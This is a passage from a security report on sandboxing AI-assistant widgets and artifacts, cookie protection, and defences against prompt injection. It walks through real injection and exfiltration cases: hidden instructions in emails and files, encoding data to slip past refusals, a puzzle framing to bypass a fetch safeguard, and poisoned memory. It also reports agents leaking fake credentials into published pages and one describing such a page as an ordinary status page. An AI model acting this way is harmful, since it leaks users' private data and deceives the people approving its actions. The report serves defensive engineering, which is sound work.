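    widgets.example     the outer frame, a small fixed page
        inner frame     the widget's HTML, under its own CSP

1. The panel opens the outer frame.
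2. The outer frame loads and sends "ready" to the panel.
3. The panel checks the sender and sends the widget's HTML.
4. The outer frame creates the inner frame and applies the CSP.
5. The widget starts and reports this through the outer frame.
6. The panel sends the delivery figures, and the widget draws them.
7. The user clicks a late delivery, and the widget asks for details.
8. The panel checks the request, runs the tool and returns the result.
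```

These steps follow MCP Apps, an extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. The extension, launched in January 2026, lets users sort or filter a tool's results without writing a new prompt for each change (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Its specification, *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), requires the panel and the outer frame to have different origins. The outer frame must have both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin`, which is safe because the origins differ.

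The inner frame inherits the outer page's policy, so the server can send the widget's policy in the outer page's header. This also applies `frame-src` to the outer page, where it can stop the widget from navigating to an outside address.

The frames communicate through `postMessage`, a browser function that lets pages on different origins exchange data. Other pages may be able to send messages to the panel too, so the panel has to check both the sender and the content:

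```
When the panel receives a message:
    ignore it unless event.source is this widget's outer frame
    ignore it unless event.origin is https://widgets.example
    refuse it unless the method is on the list for widgets
    refuse it unless the arguments have the expected form
    ask the user if the action would change or send anything
```

The source check distinguishes two widgets on the same origin. It is also the only useful sender check for a frame without an origin, because the origin of every such frame appears as "null". When the panel sends private data, it should specify the receiver's exact origin, so that the browser drops the message if another site's page has loaded in the frame. The panel shouldn't insert text from a message into its own page as HTML.

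Salomon and colleagues tell applications to validate every message from a widget, but their short code sample for the widget's side doesn't check the sender. It sends requests to a parent page of any origin and accepts any reply with the right number. The sample shows that a widget can work without a library. A developer who copies it should add the check, or another page that can reach the frame could forge a reply.

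A correctly formed message from a widget can still cause harm. The widget can request that the application post a message in the chat or add text to what the model reads, so a malicious tool can use either request for prompt injection. The widget can also request a tool call, which sends the arguments to the tool's server. The standard lets the application require the user's approval for such requests.

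OpenAI restricted one of these exchanges in 2026, according to its *Plugin UI changelog*. ChatGPT used to load a tool's input into the widget at the start, even if the tool call needed the user's approval. Since May, it has sent the input only after the user approves the call. In June, OpenAI also let users choose whether connected apps ask for approval every time, before any change, or only before important changes.

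### Claude artifacts

An artifact is a web page that Claude writes, such as a dashboard or a small tool. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* found that Anthropic gives each web artifact its own subdomain and sets its content security policy. The policy allows any script the page contains but limits connections and form submissions to the page's own origin, and it blocks WebRTC. Neither the model nor an injected instruction can add a host to those the policy allows.

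Pluto Security built an artifact that tried to send data to an outside server in five ways, including a WebSocket and an image, and the browser blocked all of them. Pluto concludes that an artifact can't contact anyone. That goes a little beyond what the test showed, because none of the five attempts used a link or navigated the frame to a new address.

A fixed policy also prevents an artifact from fetching live data from outside services. Anthropic therefore lets the surrounding page make those requests through connectors, which link Claude to services such as a calendar. The requests use the viewer's account, and the artifact's code holds no access token. When a colleague without a calendar connector opened Pluto Security's test artifact, it did not show the author's calendar and prompted the colleague to connect one.

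The frame doesn't protect private data that is already in the page when someone shares it. Pluto Security put instructions in a vendor's guide and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to follow the guide. In 10 of 85 attempts, the agent copied made-up credentials from a local file into a hidden part of an artifact and published the artifact. Anthropic's server accepted the pages without inspecting them. New artifacts are private, so an outsider would see the credentials only if the user shared the page.

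User approval offers limited protection here. By default, Claude Code asks before it publishes, but Pluto Security saw it publish 28 artifacts without a prompt in one session with looser settings. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, the model writes the description that the user approves. In one run, it described a page containing hidden credentials as an ordinary status page. An organisation can turn off outside sharing, which also makes existing public artifacts unavailable to outsiders.

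### Tools that declare their own policy

In MCP Apps, the tool's developer declares the domains a widget needs, and the chat application turns the declaration into a CSP:

| Declared field | Directives it fills |
|---|---|
| `connectDomains` | `connect-src` |
| `resourceDomains` | `script-src`, `style-src`, `img-src`, `font-src` and `media-src` |
| `frameDomains` | `frame-src` |
| `baseUriDomains` | `base-uri` |

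If the developer declares nothing, the widget can run the scripts in its own HTML but can't connect to outside servers. The application may tighten a declared policy but must not allow undeclared domains. This rule protects users from a careless application, but a dishonest developer can still declare a server to collect data. Salomon and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that applications log the policies and warn users about outside domains. Applications may also keep their own lists of permitted and forbidden domains.

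A dishonest tool maker may not need to declare a domain, because the widget can have the application call a tool on the maker's own server and pass along whatever the user typed. A declared policy is more useful when the tool maker is honest but an attacker has compromised a code library in the widget.

The specification's sample policy omits `form-action` and `webrtc`, while Anthropic's policy for artifacts includes both. A sandbox without `allow-forms` blocks form submissions anyway, but no sandbox flag blocks WebRTC. An application that uses the sample should add both directives.

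OpenAI's Apps SDK, a toolkit for building ChatGPT apps, came before MCP Apps and influenced its design. OpenAI's *Reference* explains that ChatGPT now implements the shared standard and that each submitted app needs its own origin. OpenAI reviews apps, which it now lists as plugins, before they appear in its public directory. Developers must submit a policy that allows "the exact domains the component fetches from".

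`frameDomains` is the riskiest field. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* warns that a page embedded in the widget follows its own CSP, not the widget's. A widget with no `connectDomains` could therefore pass data to an embedded page that can contact any server. OpenAI's earlier rules, in *Plugins*, strongly discouraged embedded pages and said OpenAI often refused to list apps that used them. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* now allow pages from the tool server's own domain if the developer explains what each page does and who controls it, but pages from other companies must still be essential.

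Review can also become out of date. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains that reviewers test a plugin before publication. OpenAI then scans the tool's server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. An attacker who takes over an approved server may therefore face only automated checks. OpenAI holds back tool changes that the scan flags and keeps using the approved definitions, but a server can start sending data elsewhere without any change to the tool's definition.

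Developers have also reported that ChatGPT didn't always apply the policy they expected. In *Trouble with CSP after publishing dev app*, rlittl posted a browser error showing that the widget's frame accepted scripts from jsDelivr and unpkg, which serve packages that anyone can publish. In *View CSPs not sourced anymore for apps published in store*, a developer found that ChatGPT returned no policy for an app that had declared one. If ChatGPT then used the standard's default, the app's maps would have failed to load, but no data would have leaked. Developers should therefore check the policy in the browser after publishing an app, rather than assume it matches the one they declared.

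### A declaration that is too broad

Suppose a delivery tracker at `tracker.example` supplies a widget that shows late shipments on a map. Each of its customers has a subdomain with pages they can edit. The map library comes from `cdn.example`, where anyone can publish code. The developer declares:

```
connectDomains:     https://*.tracker.example
resourceDomains:    https://*.cdn.example
frameDomains:       https://*.tracker.example
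```

An attacker could exploit each of these lines. The first lets the widget send data to any customer's subdomain. The second lets it run any code published on `cdn.example` and load images from there, because `resourceDomains` fills five directives. The third lets it embed a customer's page, which may have no CSP. Broad entries like these look normal in the specification, whose examples include jsDelivr and a wildcard for all of Cloudflare's subdomains.

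To fix this, the developer copies the map library into the widget's HTML, so the widget no longer needs `cdn.example`. The widget gets its shipment data by asking the application to call the tool, so it needs no `connectDomains`, and the application can log each request. It also stops embedding pages. Only the map images still come from outside:

```
resourceDomains:    https://tiles.tracker.example
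```

The standard lets the application tighten this further, so it permits only images from that host:

```
default-src 'none';
script-src 'unsafe-inline';
style-src 'unsafe-inline';
img-src data: https://tiles.tracker.example;
form-action 'none';
base-uri 'none';
webrtc 'block'
```

`'unsafe-inline'` is acceptable here because the frame exists to run the widget's code. The host `tiles.tracker.example` still needs the same vetting as any other allowlist entry. The tracker company can read whatever the widget sends it, and a CSP can't prevent that without blocking the map.

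### Office add-ins

An Office add-in is a web application that runs beside a message or document in programs such as Outlook and Word. Office on the web displays it in a frame, and the desktop programs display it in a separate browser view. The add-in accesses the document or mailbox through Microsoft's programming interface, within the permissions requested in its manifest, a file that describes the add-in.

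The add-in's developer hosts its pages and writes any CSP they have. The manifest can list extra domains whose pages may open inside the add-in, but that list doesn't control where scripts send data. An Outlook add-in with permission to read a message can therefore send the message's text to the developer's server.

Microsoft reviews add-ins for its store, and administrators decide which ones to deploy in their organisation. But an add-in's developer can change its hosted pages without submitting a new manifest. An attacker who takes over the server, or buys its lapsed domain, gets the permissions that users or administrators have already granted to the add-in.

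| Design | Who writes the policy | Who approves | What a dishonest or compromised tool could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude artifacts | Anthropic, for all artifacts | The user, depending on the product and settings | Make Claude hide private data in a page that the user later shares |
| MCP Apps | The tool's developer declares domains, and the application builds the CSP | The application's maker, under its own rules | Declare a server that collects data |
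| ChatGPT apps | The developer declares domains, and ChatGPT builds the CSP | OpenAI's reviewers, then automated checks | Embed a page with a loose CSP, or change its server's behaviour after review |
| Office add-ins | The add-in's developer | Microsoft for its store, administrators for their organisation | Send out whatever its permissions let it read |

### Flaws in previews and diagrams

Microsoft 365 Copilot can preview HTML that the model writes. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Rehberger used this preview to send data out, as part of a chain of flaws that also involved Copilot's memory. Microsoft has fixed the flaws under CVE-2026-24299.

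Diagrams caused a similar problem in 2025. Copilot could draw diagrams from Mermaid, a text notation for boxes and arrows. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that the researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in white text in an Excel file. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the file, it searched for the user's recent emails instead. It then drew a diagram styled as a login button, with a link that sent the encoded emails to Logue's server when the user clicked it.

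According to daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration via Mermaid Diagrams*, Microsoft fixed the flaw by removing the ability to interact with dynamic content in diagrams. The company paid Logue no bounty because Copilot was outside its reward programme at the time. An earlier Mermaid flaw in the code editor Cursor required no click because a diagram could load an external image.

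A strict `img-src` would have stopped the leak in Cursor but not the one in Copilot, which used a link. A sandboxed frame without `allow-popups` or `allow-top-navigation` could have stopped the Copilot leak. The link couldn't have opened a new tab or replaced the page, and `frame-src` on the containing page should have kept the link's target from loading inside the frame. Microsoft's fix is simpler and doesn't depend on the frame's settings, but it also removes useful links, such as one from a box in a project plan to the document that the box describes.

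## Hardening the sign-in and the conversation

The controls described so far limit what an answer can load, link to or run. An attacker can also target the sign-in session or the conversation session. Stealing the sign-in session lets an outsider use the account from another machine, and steering the conversation session makes the assistant misuse access it already has. Web developers have worked on session theft for decades and have good remedies for it, but those remedies do little to stop an attacker from steering the conversation.

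### Protecting the cookie

A sign-in cookie usually contains a long random value, and the server treats whoever presents that value as the user. Helme points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless* that a thief who has the cookie needs no password, second factor or passkey, because the user has already passed those checks.

The server sets most of the protections in the header that creates the cookie. For an assistant with its own website, the header could look like this:

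```
Set-Cookie: __Host-session=RANDOM; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly;
            SameSite=Lax; Max-Age=3600
```

| Part | What the browser does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `Secure` | Sends the cookie only over encrypted connections | Reading it on the network |
| `HttpOnly` | Hides the cookie from scripts | Copying it with an injected script |
| `SameSite` | Withholds the cookie from some requests that other sites start | Using it from another site's page |
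| `Max-Age` | Deletes the cookie after this many seconds, here one hour | Finding an old cookie on the machine |
| `__Host-` | Accepts the cookie only if it is `Secure` and tied to this exact host | Replacing it from another subdomain |

MDN's *Secure cookie configuration*, a guide for web developers, recommends all five for cookies that hold session identifiers. `Secure` matters even on a site that uses only encrypted connections. IETF's *Cookies* (2025), a revision of the cookie standard, gives the example of a webmail server that omits it. An attacker on the network can intercept any unencrypted request from the browser and redirect it to the mail host over an unencrypted connection. The browser will then send the cookie unencrypted, and the attacker can read it.

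The `SameSite` cookie attribute addresses cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which another site's page makes the user's browser send a request to a service where she is signed in. The browser attaches her cookie, so the service may accept a forged request to delete her mail. With `Strict`, the browser withholds the cookie from every request that another site starts. `Lax` allows the cookie when the user follows a link, and `None` removes the restriction.

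The `Strict` cookie setting can confuse people. In IETF's example, an employee clicks a link in her webmail to a project page on another site and gets an error because the browser didn't send the cookie that would have let her in. IETF suggests using two cookies, a `Lax` one for reading and a `Strict` one for making changes. If the `Strict` cookie is missing, she must sign in again before the site changes anything.

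The example panel comes from `chat.example` but appears in a frame on `mail.example`, so the browser treats its requests as cross-site and sends neither `Strict` nor `Lax` cookies. The panel would need `SameSite=None`, which removes the `SameSite` protection, and some browsers block such cookies in frames anyway. Serving the panel from a subdomain such as `assistant.mail.example` avoids this because browsers treat it and `mail.example` as the same site.

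### The Lenovo chatbot

In 2025, researchers used Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, to obtain session cookies. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a single message of about 400 characters that asked about a laptop and told the chatbot to answer in HTML. The answer included an image that could not load and code for the browser to run when the image failed. That code sent the page's cookies to the researchers' server.

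Lenovo's server saved the answer in the chat history, so the code ran again whenever someone opened the conversation. An attacker only had to ask for a human support agent, whose browser would then load the chat and run the code. Cybernews warned that the attacker could use the agent's cookie to log in to the support system without a password. Lenovo had taken steps to protect its systems by the time the flaw became public that August, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025).

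The cookies evidently lacked `HttpOnly`, since a script could read them. The flag would have stopped the script from copying them, but not from running. The script could still have read other customers' chats from inside the agent's browser, because the browser attaches `HttpOnly` cookies to a script's requests too. A sanitizer would have removed the code, and a nonce-based CSP would have blocked it. Cybernews recommends a sanitizer and a strict CSP, and advises companies to clean answers before storing them.

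### Making a stolen credential worth less

A stolen cookie works until it expires on the server or the server cancels it. `Max-Age` only controls when the user's own browser deletes its copy, so the server has to enforce a time limit too. If the limit is short, users have to sign in more often unless the browser renews the cookie in the background.

Revocation means cancelling a session before it expires. It takes effect immediately if the server looks up each cookie in a list of current sessions. Some services instead issue signed tokens that any of their servers can check without a lookup. These tokens stay valid until they expire, unless the servers also check a list of cancelled tokens. An assistant should check that the session is still valid before every tool call, or a task that began before the revocation will continue after it.

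Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) make a cookie nearly useless on any other machine. The browser proves every few minutes that it holds a key that never leaves the user's device:

```
At sign-in:
    the browser makes a pair of keys
    the device's security chip keeps the private key
    the server stores the public key and issues a five-minute cookie

Before the cookie expires:
    the browser signs a random challenge from the server
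    the server checks the signature and issues the next cookie
```

If a cookie lasts five minutes and malware copies it two minutes after the server issued it, the thief has three minutes to use it and can't renew it. Helme recommends a lifetime of three to five minutes at most.

*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced DBSC for Chrome on Windows in April. It reports that Google saw a "significant reduction in session theft" in protected sessions but gives no figure. Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) says that since May 28 the feature has been on for all Workspace customers who use Chrome on Windows, and administrators can't turn it off. In a browser without DBSC, a site falls back to ordinary cookies, which a thief can still use.

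DBSC is also hard to run well. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* reports that some faults at Report URI logged users out at random, and two others silently turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones. A company that adopts DBSC should therefore test periodically that a copied cookie stops working.

Programs that connect to other services often hold OAuth access tokens instead of cookies. OAuth is the standard that lets users give one service access to their data in another without sharing their password. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, describes a counterpart to DBSC for these tokens, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession.

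A token also has a scope, which lists what its holder may do. An assistant that answers questions about meetings needs to read the calendar but not to send mail. With narrow scopes, users have to approve another permission whenever they want a new feature, so developers are tempted to ask for everything at the start.

None of these measures stops an assistant from misusing a valid session. When hidden text steers the assistant, its requests still come from the right browser on the right machine with a fresh cookie, and its token covers the mail it reads. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) similarly notes that malware can still use the session while it remains on the user's device. A narrow scope reduces what a steered assistant can reach, but an email assistant must be able to read email, and an attacker who wants the mail needs no other permission.

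### Prompts carried in links

Many assistants accept a prompt in their URL, so a link on a company's intranet can open the assistant with a question already filled in. If the page also submits the question automatically, anyone who gets a user to click a link can decide what the assistant does with that user's access.

This attack resembles CSRF, since the service acts on a request that the user never meant to make. The usual defence against CSRF is a random token that the service puts in its own pages and expects back with each request. Another site can't read the token, so its forged requests fail. With a prompt in a link, the request comes from the genuine page:

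```
Ordinary forgery:
    another site's page sends the request      no token: refused

Prompt in a link:
    the link opens the assistant's own page
    that page reads the prompt from its address
    that page sends the request                valid token: accepted
```

`SameSite` fails for the same reason. Even with `Strict`, the browser withholds the cookie only from the first request, which loads the page. The IETF warns that the requests the page then makes count as same-site and carry the cookie. The server could refuse to serve the page when the cookie is missing, but then every link to the assistant from another site would fail, including harmless ones.

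The server receives the same request whether the user typed the prompt or a link supplied it. The page's own code reads a linked prompt from the address, so it can label the prompt as coming from a link before sending it to the server. An attacker who controls only the link can't change that code.

### Reprompt

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The link contained a prompt for Copilot to add private data to an address on the researchers' server and fetch that address. The prompt ran as soon as the page opened. PointGuard AI's *Copilot “Reprompt” Attack Enables Session Hijack and Data Exfiltration* dates the news reports to January 14.

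Copilot had two safeguards against leaking data through the addresses it fetched. It usually required a reason before fetching an address, and it might remove sensitive data from the address first. The researchers got around the need for a reason by presenting the request as a harmless puzzle. The data removal applied only to the first fetch. When they had Copilot twice fetch an address containing a secret test phrase, it removed the phrase the first time but sent it the second time.

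From then on, the researchers' server could direct the conversation. Each page it returned contained the next instruction, so Copilot passed on the user's name, then her local time, her location, what it had learned about her and a summary of her last conversation. The later instructions weren't in the link, so a security tool that inspected the link couldn't have identified what data the attacker wanted. The exchange continued after the user closed the chat, because her session was still valid.

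Varonis reports that Microsoft patched the flaw, but doesn't say how, and that Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected. Five months later, Varonis published SearchLeak, which began with the same kind of link in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page. The entry point was known before Reprompt, and Varonis credits Tenable with research on it in ChatGPT and LayerX Security with research on Perplexity.

### CoSnitch

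In December 2025, Varonis told Microsoft about a second set of flaws in Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that by then a prompt in a link only filled the prompt box, and the user had to press Enter to send it. But an undocumented second parameter in the address made the page send the prompt as it loaded.

The researchers learned about this parameter by asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt by itself and questioning each reason it gave. While explaining that the route was closed, Copilot named the parameter and the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. A company therefore shouldn't rely on keeping a setting secret, especially when its own model can describe it.

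Once the prompt was running, Copilot could use every service the user had connected, including Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, it retrieved an email containing a plain-text password. Copilot could then send data out with its own tool for opening web pages, and the task finished even if the user closed the tab immediately.

The third flaw didn't need a special link. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions, Copilot saved the attacker's text in its long-term memory and returned a normal-looking summary. The saved text then influenced every later conversation. In one example, it made Copilot say that a known vulnerability posed no risk.

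The saved text remained after the password was changed, all sessions were revoked and the device was re-enrolled. These usual steps after a break-in all act on the sign-in session, whereas the memory belongs to the account. The user can delete the text in Copilot's memory settings, although Varonis writes at one point that it persists forever. The United Nations University (UNU) calls reviewing and resetting those settings by hand the only reliable way to clear it.

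Microsoft patched CoSnitch on August 18, 2026, about eight months after the flaw was reported. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-24301, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and Varonis found no sign that attackers had used it.

Microsoft has not made public how it fixed the flaw. TechRadar speculates that the company told Copilot to stop explaining its safeguards. That alone would be a poor fix, since the parameter would still work for anyone who knew it. Blocking new memory entries wouldn't delete old ones, so a user who suspects an attack should check their saved memories even after the patch.

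### Seven controls, tested on both cases

The table applies seven controls to Reprompt and the two routes in CoSnitch. The results are judgements based on Varonis' descriptions, since nobody has published an experiment comparing the controls.

| Control | Reprompt | CoSnitch, by link | CoSnitch, by web page | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the prompt box without sending | Stops it unless she presses Enter | Copilot had this, and the second parameter bypassed it | No effect | One more key press |
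| Require a click or key press on the page | Stops it unless she sends the prompt | Stops it unless she sends the prompt | No effect, as she asked for the summary | Links can't start a task by themselves |
| Open links in a chat without private data or memory | Leaves little to steal | Leaves little to steal | No effect | She has to grant access before useful links work |
| Separate conversations and tenants | Protects earlier chats | Protects earlier chats but not mail | Confines the damage if memory is separate too | The assistant forgets what she told it elsewhere |
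| Reduce powers after untrusted text | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Some tasks need a new chat |
| Confirm memory writes | No effect | Protects memory only | Stops it if she refuses | Interruptions |
| End pending work when the chat closes | Cuts it short | May come too late | No effect | Long tasks need permission to continue |

When a link fills in the prompt box, the page should show the whole prompt as plain text and note that it came from a link. Varonis advises users to read such a prompt before running it, but few people will read a long one, and an attacker can put the harmful part below the visible lines. Limiting the prompt's length and removing invisible characters make this advice easier to follow.

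**Requiring a gesture.** Every prompt should pass through one function that refuses text from a link until the user has clicked or pressed a key on the assistant's own page. The click that opened the link doesn't count. Because the check is in that function, a forgotten parameter elsewhere in the code can't bypass it, as one did in CoSnitch. A user may still press Enter because she is following instructions in an email, so the remaining controls have to work even then.

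A chat that opens from a link should start without access to the user's mail, files, connected services, memory or account profile. The profile matters because the Reprompt attack collected the user's name and location. A user who wants the assistant to read their mail can turn on that access after seeing the prompt.

A company may still want one-click links on its intranet. Such a link can contain a number instead of a prompt, and the server can look up the prompt that the company wrote for that number. An outsider who sends such a link to an employee can then only make the assistant run one of the company's own prompts, which should not send or change anything.

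**Separating conversations and tenants.** A tenant is one organisation's share of a cloud service. For each search, the server should identify the user and tenant from the sign-in session, never from the model's output, so that a model steered by an attacker can't retrieve another company's files. Neither Reprompt nor CoSnitch crossed the boundary between tenants, but both could reach the user's earlier chats. Keeping each conversation's material separate would have prevented that, and a separate memory for each project would limit how far a poisoned entry spreads.

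### Removing powers after untrusted text

Only the fifth control in the table stops all three routes without depending on the user's judgement. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) give the argument for it in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that any training or filter will stop every injection, noting that image classifiers can still be fooled after more than a decade of research. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "*impossible* for that input to trigger any consequential actions".

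In an office assistant, ordinary code can enforce this with a mark on the conversation:

```
New conversation:
    may search mail, open web pages and save memories
    may send mail if the user approves

When it reads an outside email, a web page or a prompt from a link:
    the software marks the conversation

Marked conversation:
    may search mail and answer the user
    may not open web addresses, save memories or send mail
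```

Reprompt would have failed at its first fetch, because the link's prompt would have marked the conversation from the start. In CoSnitch, Copilot could have read the email with the password but couldn't have opened an address to send it out. The summarised web page would have marked the conversation before Copilot tried to save anything. Data can still leak through the answer on the screen, so the panel still needs its CSP and sanitizer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also include leaks through links in an answer among the things a restricted agent must not cause.

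The model must have no way to remove the mark. The mark should last for the rest of the conversation, because an injection may not take effect immediately. Embrace The Red's work on Copilot includes delayed tool invocation, in which the injected text triggers a tool only after a later message from the user. Anything the conversation produces should also carry the mark. Otherwise, an injection could make the assistant save the injected instructions in a document, which would then be treated as trusted in a new, unmarked conversation.

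In most conversations about email, however, the assistant will read something from outside almost immediately. A user who asks for a summary of a supplier's message and then wants the supplier's website checked would have to start again. If this happens several times a day, people will ask for the control to be turned off.

One way to keep more of the assistant's usefulness is to have it commit to its actions before it reads anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this plan-then-execute. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, and it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing her boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can change the email's contents.

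That gap matters when the assistant replies to email. One of the paper's sample tasks is to answer an email with the information its sender requests. If the sender is an attacker, the plan already includes a search of the user's mail and a message to the attacker. Hidden text in the email could widen the search and make the assistant encode the results in characters the user can't see.

The paper's dual-model design goes further by having one model plan and use tools without ever seeing untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. The first model refers to the second's output only by a placeholder name, and ordinary software fills in the actual text when it carries out the action. This keeps injected text away from the model with the tools, but a reply drafted by the second model can still leak private data if that model had access to any.

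A stricter version works for some office tasks. To collect a month's invoices, the software can show each file to a separate model that may answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The most a malicious file can then do is be wrongly counted as one. This method doesn't work for tasks that need a longer answer, such as writing a summary.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that plan-then-execute and the dual-model design would only slightly reduce an email assistant's usefulness in most cases, but they reason from examples and don't measure the effect. They also find a remaining leak in every design they consider for email, so the "provable resistance" in their abstract applies more to which actions the assistant takes than to what a message contains. The user still has to check the text of replies to outsiders, and the software should remove invisible characters before that check.

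### Memory writes and unfinished work

Before the assistant saves a memory, the application should show the user the exact text and the page or message that prompted it. The application has to write that notice itself, because a steered model could describe the entry as something harmless. Each entry should keep its source and date, so that someone can later find every entry that came from a bad page. An expiry date would also help, since entries in Copilot's memory never expired.

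Confirmation prompts, like warnings about links, work only if they are rare. Refusing all memory writes in marked conversations leaves fewer to confirm, and most of those come from things the user typed herself. It also means the assistant won't remember a useful fact from a supplier's email unless she enters it by hand.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reject the idea of asking for approval only when an email leaves the organisation. That rule would prevent a direct leak to an outsider, but an assistant compromised by prompt injection could still email a colleague in the user's name and ask them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert.

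Both of the link attacks Varonis reported kept running after the user closed the tab, so the server should cancel a task when its tab closes. Browsers don't always notify the server that a page has closed, so the page can send a short signal every few seconds, and the server can cancel the task when the signals stop. This would have cut off Reprompt's long exchange, but a single fetch takes only a second or two and may finish before the server cancels it.

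Some tasks are meant to run for an hour while the user does something else. The user can approve these individually, but a task that began with a link should never be eligible. After a suspected attack, an administrator should cancel running tasks, revoke the sign-in sessions and review the assistant's memory. The assistant's permissions for connected services need separate attention, because changing a Microsoft password doesn't necessarily end Copilot's access to a Gmail account.

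## Controlling requests that servers make for the assistant

A CSP controls only the browser that receives it, and much of an assistant's work happens on servers. Suppose an employee asks the example panel to compare a supplier's published terms with an email. Her browser contacts `api.chat.example`, which the CSP permits. A server then opens the supplier's page, another may convert an attached file, and a third may run code to build the comparison. These servers never load the chat page, so its policy doesn't affect them:

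```
Her browser:
    chat panel       ->  api.chat.example             CSP applies

Servers:
    web tool         ->  supplier.example/terms       no CSP
    file converter   ->  any address in the file      no CSP
    code sandbox     ->  any address in the code      no CSP
    link previewer   ->  any address in a message     no CSP
```

A code sandbox is an isolated machine, usually a temporary virtual one, where the assistant runs programs it has written. It is separate from the browser's sandboxed frames, which run on the user's computer.

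### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs published three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. The team had found EchoLeak under its earlier name, Aim Labs, before Cato Networks bought its parent company. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year later.

In each attack, the attacker only had to send an employee an email, which she didn't need to open. When she asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its hidden instructions, using her access to find confidential data. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection blocked none of the three attacks. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the instructions got through because they looked like legitimate requests. The attacks differed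 in how they sent the data out.

In CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put data into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically through Bing, whose server passed the data on by requesting the attacker's address. A browser policy that refused images from Bing could have stopped this attack. SearchLeak had used a similar relay but needed a click.

Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by mid-June, and Cato reported ReLeak between July 29 and August 20. The earlier fix evidently left some way to use Bing as a relay.

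**A link in a generated file (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. The injection made it save a file containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's background processing for OneDrive and SharePoint then opened the link. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that in tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

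A browser policy could not have stopped that request, because it didn't come from a browser. Cancelling the assistant's task when the user closes the tab wouldn't have helped either, because Copilot had already finished by then and the storage service carried out the remaining steps.

**The code sandbox (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot's code interpreter runs Python in a sandbox that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. The researchers got past that restriction, and the code sent confidential data directly to an outside server. Again, a browser policy did not apply to the request. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and a review raised its severity score from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected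 them.

| Route | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed in 2026 | Could a browser policy have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Bing | November 15 | Yes, by refusing images from Bing |
| Generated file | Background processing for OneDrive and SharePoint | November 11 | No |
| Code sandbox | Code that Copilot ran | September 17 | No |

Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), which summarises BleepingComputer's report, gives the same three fix dates. The image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Cato said it knew of no real attacks or affected customers.

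Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, but the complaint seems fair for the image route, because Varonis had publicly described Bing as a relay that June. The sandbox is different because Microsoft had chosen the right rule, a complete ban on network traffic, but failed to enforce it.

The researchers also used AI agents to find the weak points. Under human direction, the agents wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can automate their work in the same way, so relying on the model to refuse is riskier.

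### ShadowLeak

A year earlier, an attack on ChatGPT had worked without the user's browser. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a flaw in Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT reads sources and then writes a report. The user had connected Gmail and asked for research on that day's mail. Hidden text in one message made the agent find an employee's name and address in the inbox, add them to a URL and open it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, and the user saw no sign of it.

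OpenAI's model refused direct instructions to send personal data to an outside address, tended to search for a suspicious address online instead of opening it, and resisted putting readable personal data into an address. The researchers got past these protections by having the model encode the data first, so the layer that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports that the final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't give the number of runs.

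At the time, OpenAI restricted which image addresses ChatGPT's client would load, but Radware observed no similar limit on addresses the agent opened itself. The image restriction therefore covered only one of the two ways the same data could leave. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* describes an attack that needed no user interaction. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and confirmed the fix on September 3.

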